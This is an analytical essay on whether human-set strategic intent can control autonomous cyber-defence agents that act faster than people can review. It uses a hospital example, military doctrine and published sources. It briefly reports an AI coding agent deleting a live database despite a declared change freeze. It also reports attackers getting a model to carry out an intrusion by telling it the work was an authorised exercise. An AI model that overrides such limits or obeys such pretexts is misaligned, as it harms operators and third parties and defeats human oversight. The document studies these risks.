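# Can human-set strategic intent constrain security machines that decide faster than people?

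## Strategic intent, machine speed and what counts as a constraint

Autonomous cyber defence is software that detects an attack on a computer network, then chooses and carries out a response without a person approving each step. It might block a connection, lock an account, cut a machine off from the network or repair a flaw in a program. Simple versions, such as antivirus programs that quarantine suspicious files on their own, have existed for a long time. Newer versions use AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Much of this happens at machine speed, meaning that the action is complete before a person could have reviewed it.

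Supporters usually propose that people let machines choose the actions and give them more general instructions. In *The Intent Architect* (2026), an essay for AFCEA, an American association of military-communications professionals, the journalist David Geer argues that people should stop managing technical details and "start commanding through strategic intent". People disagree about whether such instructions still constrain the machine when nobody can review an action before it takes effect.

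### One alert, from detection to recovery

Security teams usually work through a chain of steps, several of which involve people. In an invented example, a billing clerk's account at a hospital group logs on at two in the morning to a file server the clerk has never used, and a program on that server starts copying stored passwords.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an "event" as any observable occurrence on a computer system. Networks produce far more suspicious events than people can read, so the guide advises organisations to use software to filter them to a set people can view. Here the software links the odd logon to the copying program and raises an alert. Somebody chose the filter's settings earlier, but nobody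 has yet decided anything about this alert.

An alert becomes an incident when it meets criteria the organisation wrote beforehand. Whoever applies the criteria must allow for false positives, which are legitimate activity flagged as an attack. For example, the clerk may be covering a night shift, or the program may belong to an administrator. In triage, an analyst checks that the incident is real, estimates how serious and urgent it is, and ranks it against other open incidents. The rank depends on factors such as how critical the machine is, how far the intruder has got and how easily the hospital could recover. Nelson and colleagues call these judgements of risk and priority "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the process.

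Then someone has to choose a strategy. Cutting the server off at once limits the damage. Leaving the intruder in place for a while may reveal more about the attack, but the intruder may use that time to reach other systems.

Approval comes next. An incident policy normally names the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, and senior leaders may reserve the decisions with the largest effects, such as shutting down a critical service. The analyst could probably isolate the clerk's laptop without approval, but the file server holds records for six wards, so the analyst phones the manager on call. How long the hospital can safely wait depends on breakout time, the time from an intruder's first foothold to their move to another machine or to higher privileges. In Geer's illustrative scenario, a busy analyst takes twenty minutes over an alert, and by then the data have gone. He gives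 no measurement to support the twenty-minute figure.

The next stage is containment, which means cutting off a machine, account or network segment so that an intruder cannot go further. Nelson and colleagues already suggest that organisations consider automating some of this, for example by having software quarantine malware or move an infected machine to an isolated network. They also recommend that staff remain able to choose containment actions by hand, instead of or in addition to the automatic ones. The team then moves to eradication, in which it deletes the malware, disables the stolen accounts and fixes the weakness that let the intruder in. Recovery, the return to normal work from clean backups and rebuilt machines, often takes weeks or months. People decide when to begin it, because restoring a system can itself interrupt the service.

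Autonomous defence removes people from the decisions in the middle of this chain. They still set the criteria, policy and settings before any alert, and decide what to do once the machine has contained the intruder. Even cautious authors disagree about how much to automate. The slides *Agentic AI and Security* (June 2026) recommend that organisations authorise containment in advance, but not remediation, and leave irreversible actions to people. Nelson and colleagues would also consider automating some eradication.

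### The four parts of strategic intent

The idea of governing by intent comes from armies. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 1-1, Mission Command* traces it to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who gave his commanders an overarching intent and left them free to choose the approach. Subordinates need this freedom because, as the Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* explains, they may lose all contact with their commander from the time an order is issued until the next lull in the fight. Machine speed has the same effect, because even when the line to headquarters is open, there is no time to use it.

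For a security team, strategic intent is what the people in charge set in advance. It has four parts, which the hospital might fill in as follows.

- The outcome wanted: wards can reach patient records, and intruders cannot take them.
- The order of priorities: patient care comes before confidentiality, and both come before office systems.
- The prohibitions: never disconnect intensive-care equipment, and never delete logs.
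- The acceptable risk: the amount of expected harm, from attacks and from mistaken responses, that the hospital agrees to bear.

All of these are familiar from existing practice. Nelson and colleagues expect an organisation to set out its mission, priorities, constraints and risk tolerance. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication 6-0, Mission Command* (2024) includes both risk acceptance and commander's intent in its account of mission command, which means telling people what to achieve and letting them decide how.

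Acceptable risk is the part people most easily leave out, and it determines how probable an attack must be before the machine acts. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *L* the loss from leaving a real attack alone, and *C* the loss from isolating a computer by mistake. Suppose, for simplicity, that isolation stops a real attack without further loss. Isolation is then the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If a missed attack causes a loss of 9 units and wrongly isolating an office laptop causes a loss of 1, the software should isolate the laptop at any probability above 10 per cent. If wrongly isolating a ward's server causes a loss of 81, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. Somebody sets these values in every deployment, even if only by keeping the vendor's defaults.

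Geer's sample instruction is useful to compare with the list. He imagines an agent with advance permission to keep core services running 99.9 per cent of the time while instantly isolating any machine that shows unauthorised lateral movement (an intruder moving from one machine to another). The uptime figure is an outcome, and it allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. The isolation clause is closer to a rule. The instruction lacks an order of priorities for when the machine showing the movement is itself a core service, as the hospital's file server is.

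Network engineers have worked for some time on distinguishing intent from rules. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), a research-group document that is not an internet standard, defines intent as a set of goals and outcomes that doesn't specify how to achieve them. A rule typically has an event that triggers it, conditions to check and actions to carry out. One of the document's examples of what is not intent is a firewall rule that denies traffic to one range of addresses unless the traffic comes from another specified range. An example of intent is to keep a customer's traffic off a particular vendor's equipment, even if service gets worse. Because that statement includes the trade-off, an engineer or a program can reason from it in an unforeseen case. A set of rules doesn't provide that guidance, and when two rules conflict, a person or some outside logic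 has to resolve the conflict.

A playbook is a list of steps for people to carry out in a given scenario, such as a ransomware infection. It covers the "how", and Nelson and colleagues concede that detailed procedures for every possible situation are impossible. A single order ("isolate server 12 now") is finished once someone has carried it out, whereas intent stays in force until the people who set it change it. A system that meets the intent at first can therefore gradually stop meeting it, a problem Clemm and colleagues call "intent drift".

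"Intent" has other meanings in security. *Intent Is the New Epicenter of Agentic Security*, from the consultancy Forrester, distinguishes five layers of intent, including the purpose of the person typing a request and the course of action the agent selected. Strategic intent belongs to the organisation and stands above both.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People in the field use a few phrases to describe the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine makes every decision without anyone taking part as it runs. Dan Fein, a product executive at Darktrace, which sells software of this kind, added a common hybrid in Dark Reading's *4 Ways to Handle AI Decision-Making in Cybersecurity* (2023), in which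 the machine handles most events alone and asks for a decision in exceptional cases that people have defined. The hospital could let software isolate laptops on its own but require it to call the manager before isolating ward servers. This would in effect set an action envelope, the set of actions, targets and conditions within which a machine may act without asking.

The case against keeping a person in the loop is that it causes delay. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a Cipher Brief opinion article on warfare, argues that a decision cycle runs at human speed as long as a person handles the "decide" step, however good that person's tools are.

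"On the loop" is the less precise term. Geer models it on a US Air Force project that fits F-16 fighters with autonomous flying software, in which a pilot oversees the software and can start or stop particular algorithms in flight. In Fein's looser version, the machine takes all the actions and the operator can review the outcomes. A person who reviews outcomes may have no chance to stop anything. Whether they can intervene depends on override time, the time a qualified person needs to notice a wrong action, understand it and stop it. If the software isolates the ward server in two seconds and the analyst needs ten minutes to recognize the mistake, the analyst is not actually on the loop, at least for the first ten minutes, even if the job description says so.

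### Wiener's statement of the problem

The classic statement of this difficulty is Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He disputed the belief that people must always be able to interfere with a machine because people made it. His evidence was a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat the person who had programmed it.

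Wiener's argument depends on machines being far faster than people at a limited range of tasks, not on their being cleverer. Their makers may eventually be able to work out why a machine did what it did, but nothing guarantees that they will do so before it finishes. Human criticism may therefore have no effect until "long after it is relevant". Wiener traced the danger to a mismatch between human and machine time scales, and he noted that such a mismatch causes trouble whichever side is faster.

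An off switch does not solve this, because the operator needs timely information to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about his body's position. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned first. In Wiener's slower, industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory sets it to maximum production and goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

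From this he concluded that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before it finishes, they need to be certain beforehand that the purpose they have given it is the one "which we really desire" and not an imitation of it. He also worried that in war, a machine that had learned from war games with the wrong rules of victory might win on points at the cost of national survival.

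Speed and irrevocability both matter in that condition, but in cyber defence a fast action is often reversible. If a machine isolates a laptop, a technician can reconnect it. Wiping a disk that has no backup is just as fast but permanent. Many other actions can be reversed although their consequences remain. A hospital can reconnect a ward's server after an hour, for example, but by then a doctor may have prescribed a drug without seeing the patient's allergy record. Wiener's demand matters most for actions that are permanent or have lasting consequences. He offered no method for meeting it. He came closest when he said that people's understanding of their machines must keep pace with the machines' performance, but he thought that programming of this sort tends to take that understanding away from the designer and the operator.

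### What makes human control meaningful

Wiener explained what goes wrong when the purpose is wrong, but he did not spell out what it takes for people to be in control when they act only beforehand. Philosophers came to that question through autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven provided such a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

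They argued that being in the loop is not enough for control, because a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They instead set two necessary conditions, adapted from philosophical work on moral responsibility.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A detector at the hospital might similarly have learned that attacks happen at night. It would catch the intruder at 2 a.m. and seem excellent, but it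 could also lock out a nurse on a late shift or miss the same intruder at noon.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A familiar precedent is the drunk driver, who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case closer to machine speed, in which airline pilots defer by default to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. The pilot is then responsible largely for having checked beforehand, personally or through others, that the system would allow the right thing to happen.

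Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because they think control need not be close in time or space to its effect. On their account, intent set in advance can therefore count as control in principle. But they doubt that the commanders of their day understood such weapons well enough to meet the tracing condition. They describe a gap that could open in any security department. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that someone else is responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the system, so no single person has both the understanding and the responsibility that tracing requires.

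A system can satisfy this account without being good, since it may track the reasons of someone with bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require only sufficient responsiveness, and how much is sufficient depends on the context, so a hospital should expect more than an online shop.

### Four tests

Tracking and tracing set no time limit, so a system could respond well to its owners' reasons in nearly all cases and still do something ruinous in one before anyone noticed. Wiener supplies the missing condition about time. The word "constrain" implies a further condition, that an instruction must rule out at least some possible actions. Strategic intent therefore meaningfully constrains a machine if it passes four tests.

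1. The intent rules some actions out, and someone other than its author could tell which.
2. The machine's behaviour changes when the intent changes.
3. Something blocks a breach, or someone catches it, before the harm is irreversible.
4. An identifiable person understood what the organisation delegated.

A team can test whether intent changes a machine's behaviour by replaying one alert under two different statements of intent and comparing the responses. Either a runtime monitor or a person can stop a breach of that intent. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks each action against fixed rules and can block it before it takes effect. A person can stop a breach if they can override the machine before the harm becomes irreversible.

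The firewall rule from Clemm and colleagues denies traffic to one range of addresses unless it comes from another. It states clearly what is forbidden, and the firewall drops a forbidden packet before it arrives, so no forbidden traffic does any harm. An administrator who wrote the rule and can still explain it meets the requirement for an identifiable person, although many organisations run rules that no current employee remembers writing. The rule constrains traffic very well, but it does not adapt when the organisation's priorities change. If the hospital decides that access to records outranks confidentiality during a mass-casualty emergency, the firewall will keep dropping a neighbouring hospital's requests until someone rewrites the rule. The administrator and the firewall together may follow the hospital's intent, but only as fast as the administrator works.

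"Keep us safe" has the opposite fault, because it states a purpose but rules out almost nothing. Software could arguably obey it by disconnecting every ward, to protect the records from theft, or by disconnecting nothing, to spare patients an interruption. Without agreement on what would violate the instruction, neither a runtime monitor nor an analyst can detect a violation. Changing the words to "keep us very safe" might well alter what an AI agent does, but nobody at the hospital could predict in which direction. The director who signed the instruction is easy to identify but cannot have understood what it delegated, because its content was still undecided. A trusted colleague of twenty years might follow the same instruction well by drawing on shared experience of what matters to the hospital. With software, the director would be relying on whatever meaning the vendor and the training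 data had supplied.

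## The view that people should set goals and limits and let machines act

People who favour delegation want an accountable person to set goals and limits in advance, let software act immediately within them, and review the results later. The goals and limits would be more specific than "keep us safe" but less specific than a firewall rule. Supporters argue that some attacks finish before anyone can approve a response, and that approving every response wears analysts out. They also think people are better at weighing goals and trade-offs than at judging thousands of separate events.

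David Geer's AFCEA essay describes a scenario in which an attacker uses AI to find an unknown flaw in a supplier's cloud service and within seconds starts moving through the connected network. The defending commander has already authorised an AI agent to keep core services running 99.9 per cent of the time while "instantly isolating any node exhibiting unauthorized lateral movement". The agent isolates the machine and closes the flaw with an automatically generated patch in milliseconds. The commander then reviews its actions and decides whether the organisation needs a larger change, such as moving to a backup provider. Patching at that speed is optimistic, and less realistic than isolation, because Geer models it on a US military research programme that, by his account, cut repair times from months to days.

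### Speed and fatigue

At the RSAC security conference in San Francisco in March 2026, several security executives argued that people respond too slowly. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said that waiting for a person is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", as Witts (2026) reported in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*. He said that breakout times had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds. His colleague Nick Godfrey wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2026) that an average company analyst spends 30 minutes triaging one alert. If both figures are right, the analyst needs about sixty times as long as the intruder. Google sells AI defences, so it has a commercial interest in such figures.

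The argument holds even without such extreme numbers, as long as some attacks finish within the time that approval takes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, gives the example of a machine that is already sending stolen data out of the network. He compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When the available time is too short, nobody can meaningfully approve the action, and the organisation has to either let the security machine act within limits or not automate the action.

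Fatigue would remain a problem even if attackers slowed down. At 30 minutes an alert, an analyst gets through 16 in an eight-hour shift. Geer would give machines the 90 per cent of threats that follow known patterns and leave people the 10 per cent that look unusual, although he cites no source for the split. He adds that an attacker can generate thousands of scam messages and attack variants for pennies, while every response that waits for approval costs some of an analyst's salary. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, told the RSAC panel that her field already relies least on the controls that depend on human behaviour. She also worried that people would be left with the boring job of checking off an AI's actions.

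Bored people stop checking. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people supervising a usually reliable system become complacent, experts included, and that training does little to prevent it. From this he hypothesises that when there are many actions to check, auditors who examine a sample will catch more of the machine's errors than operators who approve every action, but he reports no experiment of his own. Even if he is right, an audit finds a mistake after it has happened, whereas an attentive operator could have prevented it, so sampling is better only where the organisation can tolerate finding mistakes late.

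PayPal already leaves people out of some responses. Its head of security, Shaun Khalfan, told the panel that it does so in certain "high-confidence use cases", where it has "100% certainty" that a pattern is harmful. No detector is literally certain, but if this one were, PayPal would not have to weigh the harm of isolating a machine by mistake against the harm of missing an attack. Geer's order, however, covers any unauthorised lateral movement, which an agent will often have to infer from ambiguous evidence.

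Other security leaders were more cautious. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) quotes David Boda, who runs security at the British lender Nationwide Building Society. He would not let an agent lead his defence today, but he considers it part of his job to make that possible because criminals will adopt the technology. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx said many organisations have security practices too immature for a larger workforce, let alone an AI in control. The panel is good evidence that senior people at large companies hold this view and that at least one acts on it. None of the speakers gave figures on how often their automated responses were wrong.

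### What people judge better

Geer expects people to notice when something about an attack makes no strategic sense. He imagines an attacker flooding a network with decoy traffic while the real attack goes through a neglected channel. The software might mistake the decoy for the real attack. A commander who has wider intelligence, and time to think because the machine is handling the routine work, might ask why the adversary is letting them see this traffic. That seems plausible, but Geer offers no evidence that commanders do notice such things, and the software may have acted on the decoy before anyone asks.

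Ghanem's version of the argument does not depend on people being more perceptive than machines. An automated check compares a system with a stated requirement. If the requirement permits the harm or omits the case that matters, the system passes and the harm follows. Only whoever owns the requirement can decide what it should have been. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program from the same specification. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous, so adding more machine checkers would not have fully solved the problem.

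The hospital cannot decide from network data alone whether a ward should lose access to its patient records for ten minutes to stop a thief from copying them, because the answer depends on what the hospital owes its patients. Ghanem's claim is about who has the right to decide, so it would still hold even if software became much better than people at predicting consequences. But it does not imply that people can write their decision down clearly.

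### Deciding earlier

DeSouza told SiliconANGLE (2026) that AI agents would do the defending, while people would write the policies, guardrails and strategies and monitor what happened. This description is too general to distinguish a well-run security department from a negligent one.

Ghanem proposes a more specific scheme, in which an accountable person approves in advance an "action envelope", the set of actions the machine may take on its own. The machine carries out these actions immediately, and people audit a sample of them. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it. The main condition for including an action in the envelope is that the organisation can undo it within a tolerable time. Under this scheme, the hospital could let software isolate a server without approval only if staff had built and tested a way to restore it automatically.

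Ghanem defends this arrangement by separating three jobs that people often lump together as "human oversight". An operator approves or performs single actions. A supervisor watches a stream of them and can halt it. An accountable owner decides what the machine is for, accepts the remaining risk and answers for what happens. Removing the operator from a fast decision leaves the owner's authority intact, and each widening of the machine's limits is recorded under the name of the person who agreed to it.

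I think this is the best point in favour of the view, because the realistic alternative is often worse than it sounds.

An analyst who clicks "approve" five hundred times a day formally accepts each risk but has probably thought about very few of them. An owner who spends a week deciding which servers the software may isolate has at least considered the question. This advantage disappears if the owner signs whatever the vendor proposes. Ghanem also concedes that the owner's accountability depends on current law, which a country could change.

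A 2025 incident in his paper shows why the envelope cannot consist of instructions alone. An AI coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its users had explicitly declared a freeze on changes. The company was able to undo the damage by restoring the data from a snapshot.

### The military model

Geer's language of commanders and intent comes from mission command. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues summarise the Australian version in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). A commander's intent states an operation's purpose, general method and end state (how things should stand when it is over). It often includes constraints, assumptions and resources. In *Mission Command* (2020), the US military's Joint Staff J7 advises commanders to add guidance on risk, including where they will accept it and who may take how much.

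The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* explains why subordinates may depart from the plan. Every mission has a task, the action to take, and an intent, the reason for it. *Warfighting* gives the example "Control the bridge in order to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river." If the enemy begins crossing by boat a mile upstream, a unit that stays on the bridge carries out its task but defeats its purpose. The Marine Corps ranks intent above task because events can make a task obsolete while the reason for it still holds. Subordinates therefore have a duty to adapt without waiting for permission, and they tell the commander what they have done.

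The equivalent order at the hospital might be "isolate the file server to keep the intruder away from patient records". If the intruder has already copied the records to a second machine, software that followed the order's purpose would cut off the second machine too.

An order can be this short because the people receiving it already know a great deal. Marines should understand the intent of commanders at least two levels above them. The Corps wants officers to work together long enough that a few familiar phrases are enough, and to talk in person where possible, because tone and gesture also carry meaning. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Creating Effective Command and Control* compares the result to a jazz band whose members can improvise and still play together, which it attributes to a common ethos and repeated practice. Seniors must trust subordinates to act within the intent, and subordinates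 must trust seniors to support them when they make mistakes. One senior officer told the Joint Staff that trust can't be "surged," meaning that it can't be built quickly when it is needed.

Geer borrows the commander's authority and the short order, but offers little to replace the years of shared practice. His main suggestion is a dashboard that explains each action in a sentence, for example that the agent isolated a server because it was 98 per cent confident of a particular attack. These explanations could help the commander understand the machine's actions, but they give the machine no more information about what the commander intends.

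### Whether an AI agent can receive intent

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, US Air Force cyber officer Cody Nichols (2026) argues that armed forces should treat AI agents as subordinates rather than tools. Commanders would first learn what an agent can do, then phrase their intent to fit its abilities, and then build trust by watching how it performs when they are out of contact.

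He says he knows that agents can receive intent because he failed at giving it, refined it and eventually learned how. His evidence comes from a hobby project in his basement, where dozens of agents run on graphics cards and small computers and hunt for underpriced AI hardware before resellers can buy it. He acknowledges that this evidence is limited, because nobody else audits the system and he loses only his own money when it fails. The project shows that one experienced officer can get useful work out of agents with orders written in a military style, but it cannot show whether the agents grasp his purpose or he has simply learned which wording works. It also doesn't test the agents against an intruder who is trying to fool them.

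*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) makes larger claims for the technology. According to the paper, an agent built on a large language model (an AI model trained on vast amounts of text) can read a transcript of a commander's spoken intent alongside a fragmentary drone report, set its own sub-goals and decide when to ask a person for help. Older software needed its inputs in fixed formats, so these abilities matter. But the agent may still interpret an ambiguous order differently from the person who gave it.

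Hepworth and colleagues favour commanding machines through intent, but their assessment is mixed. Following Bunker's 2020 judgement, they mark whether each principle of mission command applies to machines. Competence and risk acceptance apply. Mutual trust does not, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative all get "Yes and No". Simple tasks translate well into orders for a machine, whereas broad missions contain implied actions that depend on context. Bunker's judgement predates today's language models, so some of the "Yes and No" entries may deserve a more generous mark now, though better language skills would not change the entry for trust.

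### Qualification instead of shared background

An analyst with ten years at the hospital would bring local knowledge to Geer's order. She knows that the imaging archive contacts every ward overnight, which looks like lateral movement but isn't. She also knows that the official list of core services omits an old server that the blood bank depends on, and that the director would rather lose payroll for a week than the blood bank for an hour. An AI agent may have a good deal of general information about hospitals and might infer that blood banks matter, but it will lack information about the old server unless someone provides it or the agent finds it.

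Supporters can reply that the agent doesn't need her background if its job is small enough. An agent that only isolates office laptops, for example, doesn't need to know about the blood bank. The military sources partly support this reply. The Marine Corps accepts that detailed control may suit procedural or technical tasks better than broad intent, and the Joint Staff J7 paper recommends giving subordinates different amounts of freedom according to their abilities.

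Testing would then show whether it does that job well. Nichols wants commanders to qualify agents task by task, because overall measures of ability hide strange gaps. He cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The model solved a robotics task rated at 30 hours of human work in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

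Security teams could adapt existing methods. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk told IT Brew that companies should log an AI's decisions, have a person review whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the person only as agreement approaches 100 per cent. The Joint Staff authors advise commanders to check how a sample of people interpret an order before issuing it. This check is easier with software, because a team can test how an agent interprets the same draft order in a thousand invented situations overnight.

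It takes many tests to show that an agent handles rare events reliably. Six successes in six attempts are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 61 per cent. To show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a team needs about 3,000 consecutive successes on cases that resemble the ones it will meet in use. A hospital group may well accumulate 3,000 laptop alerts, but it is unlikely to accumulate 3,000 intrusions into intensive care. Degges's agreement score can also mislead when attacks are rare. If one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, an agent that dismisses every alert will agree with a perfect analyst 99.9 per cent of the time and miss every attack.

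A qualification also expires. Nichols would test a model again after any retraining, and Ghanem would repeat his measurements whenever a model or vendor changes. Nichols also notes that agents can fail together in a way that people usually do not, because a thousand agents may be copies of the same model with the same flaw. A commander also cannot discipline an agent as he would a careless officer, so Nichols accepts that the responsibility falls on whoever deployed it. He would keep agents away from physical force for now.

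Qualification and narrow scope can therefore replace shared background for frequent, well-understood tasks whose mistakes the organisation can reverse. These tasks include a large amount of useful work and much of what exhausts analysts. But armies developed mission command for situations that nobody had planned for, and a test can only cover situations that somebody thought to include. Narrowing the task also gives the agent less freedom to depart from the plan, which makes the arrangement more like ordinary automation with limits that people have derived from their own intent.

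Geer's order requires more than that. A team could qualify an agent to isolate office laptops that show unauthorised lateral movement. But "any node" includes the file server that holds the records of six wards, and the director could not infer from an agent's perfect score on laptops whether the agent would leave that server running when it should.

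## The view that goals set in advance do not amount to control

Sceptics think orders like Geer's would fall short of control even if they were perfectly worded. If the hospital's director had written a perfect order, she would still have made only a general decision in advance, and nobody would have decided to cut off this particular server at two in the morning. Wiener warned that human criticism could come too late to matter. Some current critics go further and doubt that an action nobody could have stopped was under anyone's authority.

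### Actions that finish before anyone can intervene

Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, made this case in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. American policy calls for human judgement over autonomous weapons, he writes, but nothing built into the weapons ensures that anyone exercises it before an action is complete. If a system acts by default while a person watches, in practice it lacks authority for anything it finishes before that person can intervene. The commander must answer for the result but "never owned the decision". An enemy who knows that the supervision is a formality can also plan around it.

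Oktenli next argues that an autonomous system can cause harm through a sequence of actions, such as moving, scanning and opening things, that each look permissible alone. A check on single actions cannot detect this harm. Suppose the hospital's software may isolate any office laptop that shows signs of intrusion. Over an hour it isolates thirty of them, each for a good reason, including every laptop in the pharmacy. This closes the pharmacy, which the director never agreed to, even though she permitted each isolation.

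Oktenli also argues that attackers can trick an AI model into doing things it would otherwise refuse to do. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed an intrusion into roughly thirty organisations in which a state-linked group had told a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model carried out most of the intrusion, and people stepped in at only a few points. Oktenli concludes that commanders shouldn't rely only on safeguards inside the model, because anyone who can influence its input can often change which actions it treats as permitted.

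The argument about small steps is the hardest of these to answer, but it also counts against human approval. An analyst asked to review the thirty isolations one by one would probably have approved them all, since each request looked reasonable. A limit on the total, such as five machines per department per hour, would have stopped the software at the sixth laptop. The director could set that limit in advance, but such limits cover only the combinations somebody has thought of.

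Oktenli thinks slowing machines down to human speed would concede the advantage to an adversary. He instead wants a mechanism outside the AI model to check permission at the point of action. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none came. Its freedom to act would also depend on the target. It might collect sensor data or change position by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval.

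This would not have saved the pharmacy. A rule based on the importance of the target flags a harmful sequence only when one of the steps touches something important, and no single pharmacy laptop is important. Aborting by default is also better suited to attack weapons than to network defence. Holding fire usually leaves the target as it was, but if software does not isolate the file server, a thief can keep copying records.

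### What a reviewer adds

The Cipher Brief's May 2026 essay on machine speed argues that having a person check a machine's decisions before they take effect often achieves very little. If reviewers redo the machine's work, the organisation loses much of the advantage of having the machine, and if they don't, the essay argues, there is little reason to have them. Once the machine works faster than people can follow, or does things they could not do themselves, checking turns into approving and, under pressure, into rubber-stamping, which delays decisions without making them safer.

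One of the author's examples is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that operators under extreme pressure to strike quickly approved lists they had no time to verify. The other example involves no AI. The Pentagon restricts foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter code changes for engineers in China. ProPublica reported that the escorts often did not understand the changes. They lacked skill more than time, so slowing the work down would not have made them better reviewers. The author takes both cases from press reports, and neither includes a rate at which reviewers missed mistakes.

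The author accepts that reviewers sometimes catch obvious errors that an AI is bad at recognising, and that their corrections can help improve it. But the dilemma is still overstated, because a reviewer who has information the machine lacks can add a lot without redoing its work. The hospital's analyst could phone the billing clerk and ask whether he has just logged on, which takes a few minutes and repeats none of the software's analysis.

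Whether the call is worth the delay depends on the machine. As before, a missed attack is a loss of 9 units, wrongly isolating a laptop is a loss of 1 and wrongly isolating a ward's server is a loss of 81. Suppose the software estimates an 80 per cent probability of a real attack, and the call always establishes whether the attack is real. If a real intruder does *d* units of damage during the call, calling first has an expected loss of 0.8 × *d*.

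- For the laptop, isolating at once has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Calling first is better only if *d* is below 0.25, which is less than 3 per cent of the full loss.
- For the server, isolating at once costs 0.2 × 81 = 16.2 and doing nothing costs 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Calling first is better whenever *d* is below 9, meaning whenever the intruder has not already done all the damage by the time the clerk answers.

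So the same phone call is nearly always a waste of time for the laptop and nearly always worth making for the server.

This is probably compatible with the essay, which also rejects a single rule for all cases. The essay favours more autonomy in cyber defence than in warfare, because cyber operations do not directly endanger lives on the same scale as strikes. Where review has become a formality, it argues that organisations should either make the review genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its job, or admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls accordingly.

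### Approving each action or withholding the authority

Some sceptics conclude that a person should approve every consequential action. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) describe a system that exceeds its commander's intent as "insubordination by algorithm". They would use AI to support people but keep human judgement "on matters of consequence". They argue that commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace of events, whereas systems built for speed may react to each other until nobody can follow the escalation.

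MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical software functions. Geer's automatically generated patch would presumably have to wait for that approval if it altered such a function. The rule may not cover isolating a machine, because that changes no code.

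A rule that people must approve consequential actions depends on which actions count as consequential. Somebody has to decide that before the alert arrives, and the machine will act alone on the rest. People who want such a rule therefore still rely on an instruction given in advance, though for fewer actions.

Other sceptics would withhold the authority altogether where nobody can review an action in time. Among security chiefs, David Boda of Nationwide comes closest to this position. IT Brew reported his refusal to let an agent lead his defence, although his remark leaves room for agents in smaller roles. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, quotes him as saying that today's AI systems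 are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, though the weapons may prove critical to national defence.

Boda and Amodei could both change their minds if the technology proved reliable. The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, wants a lasting ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that more than 120 countries met in Geneva in November and failed to agree on binding rules. They gave themselves two more years to make proposals, which might not be binding.

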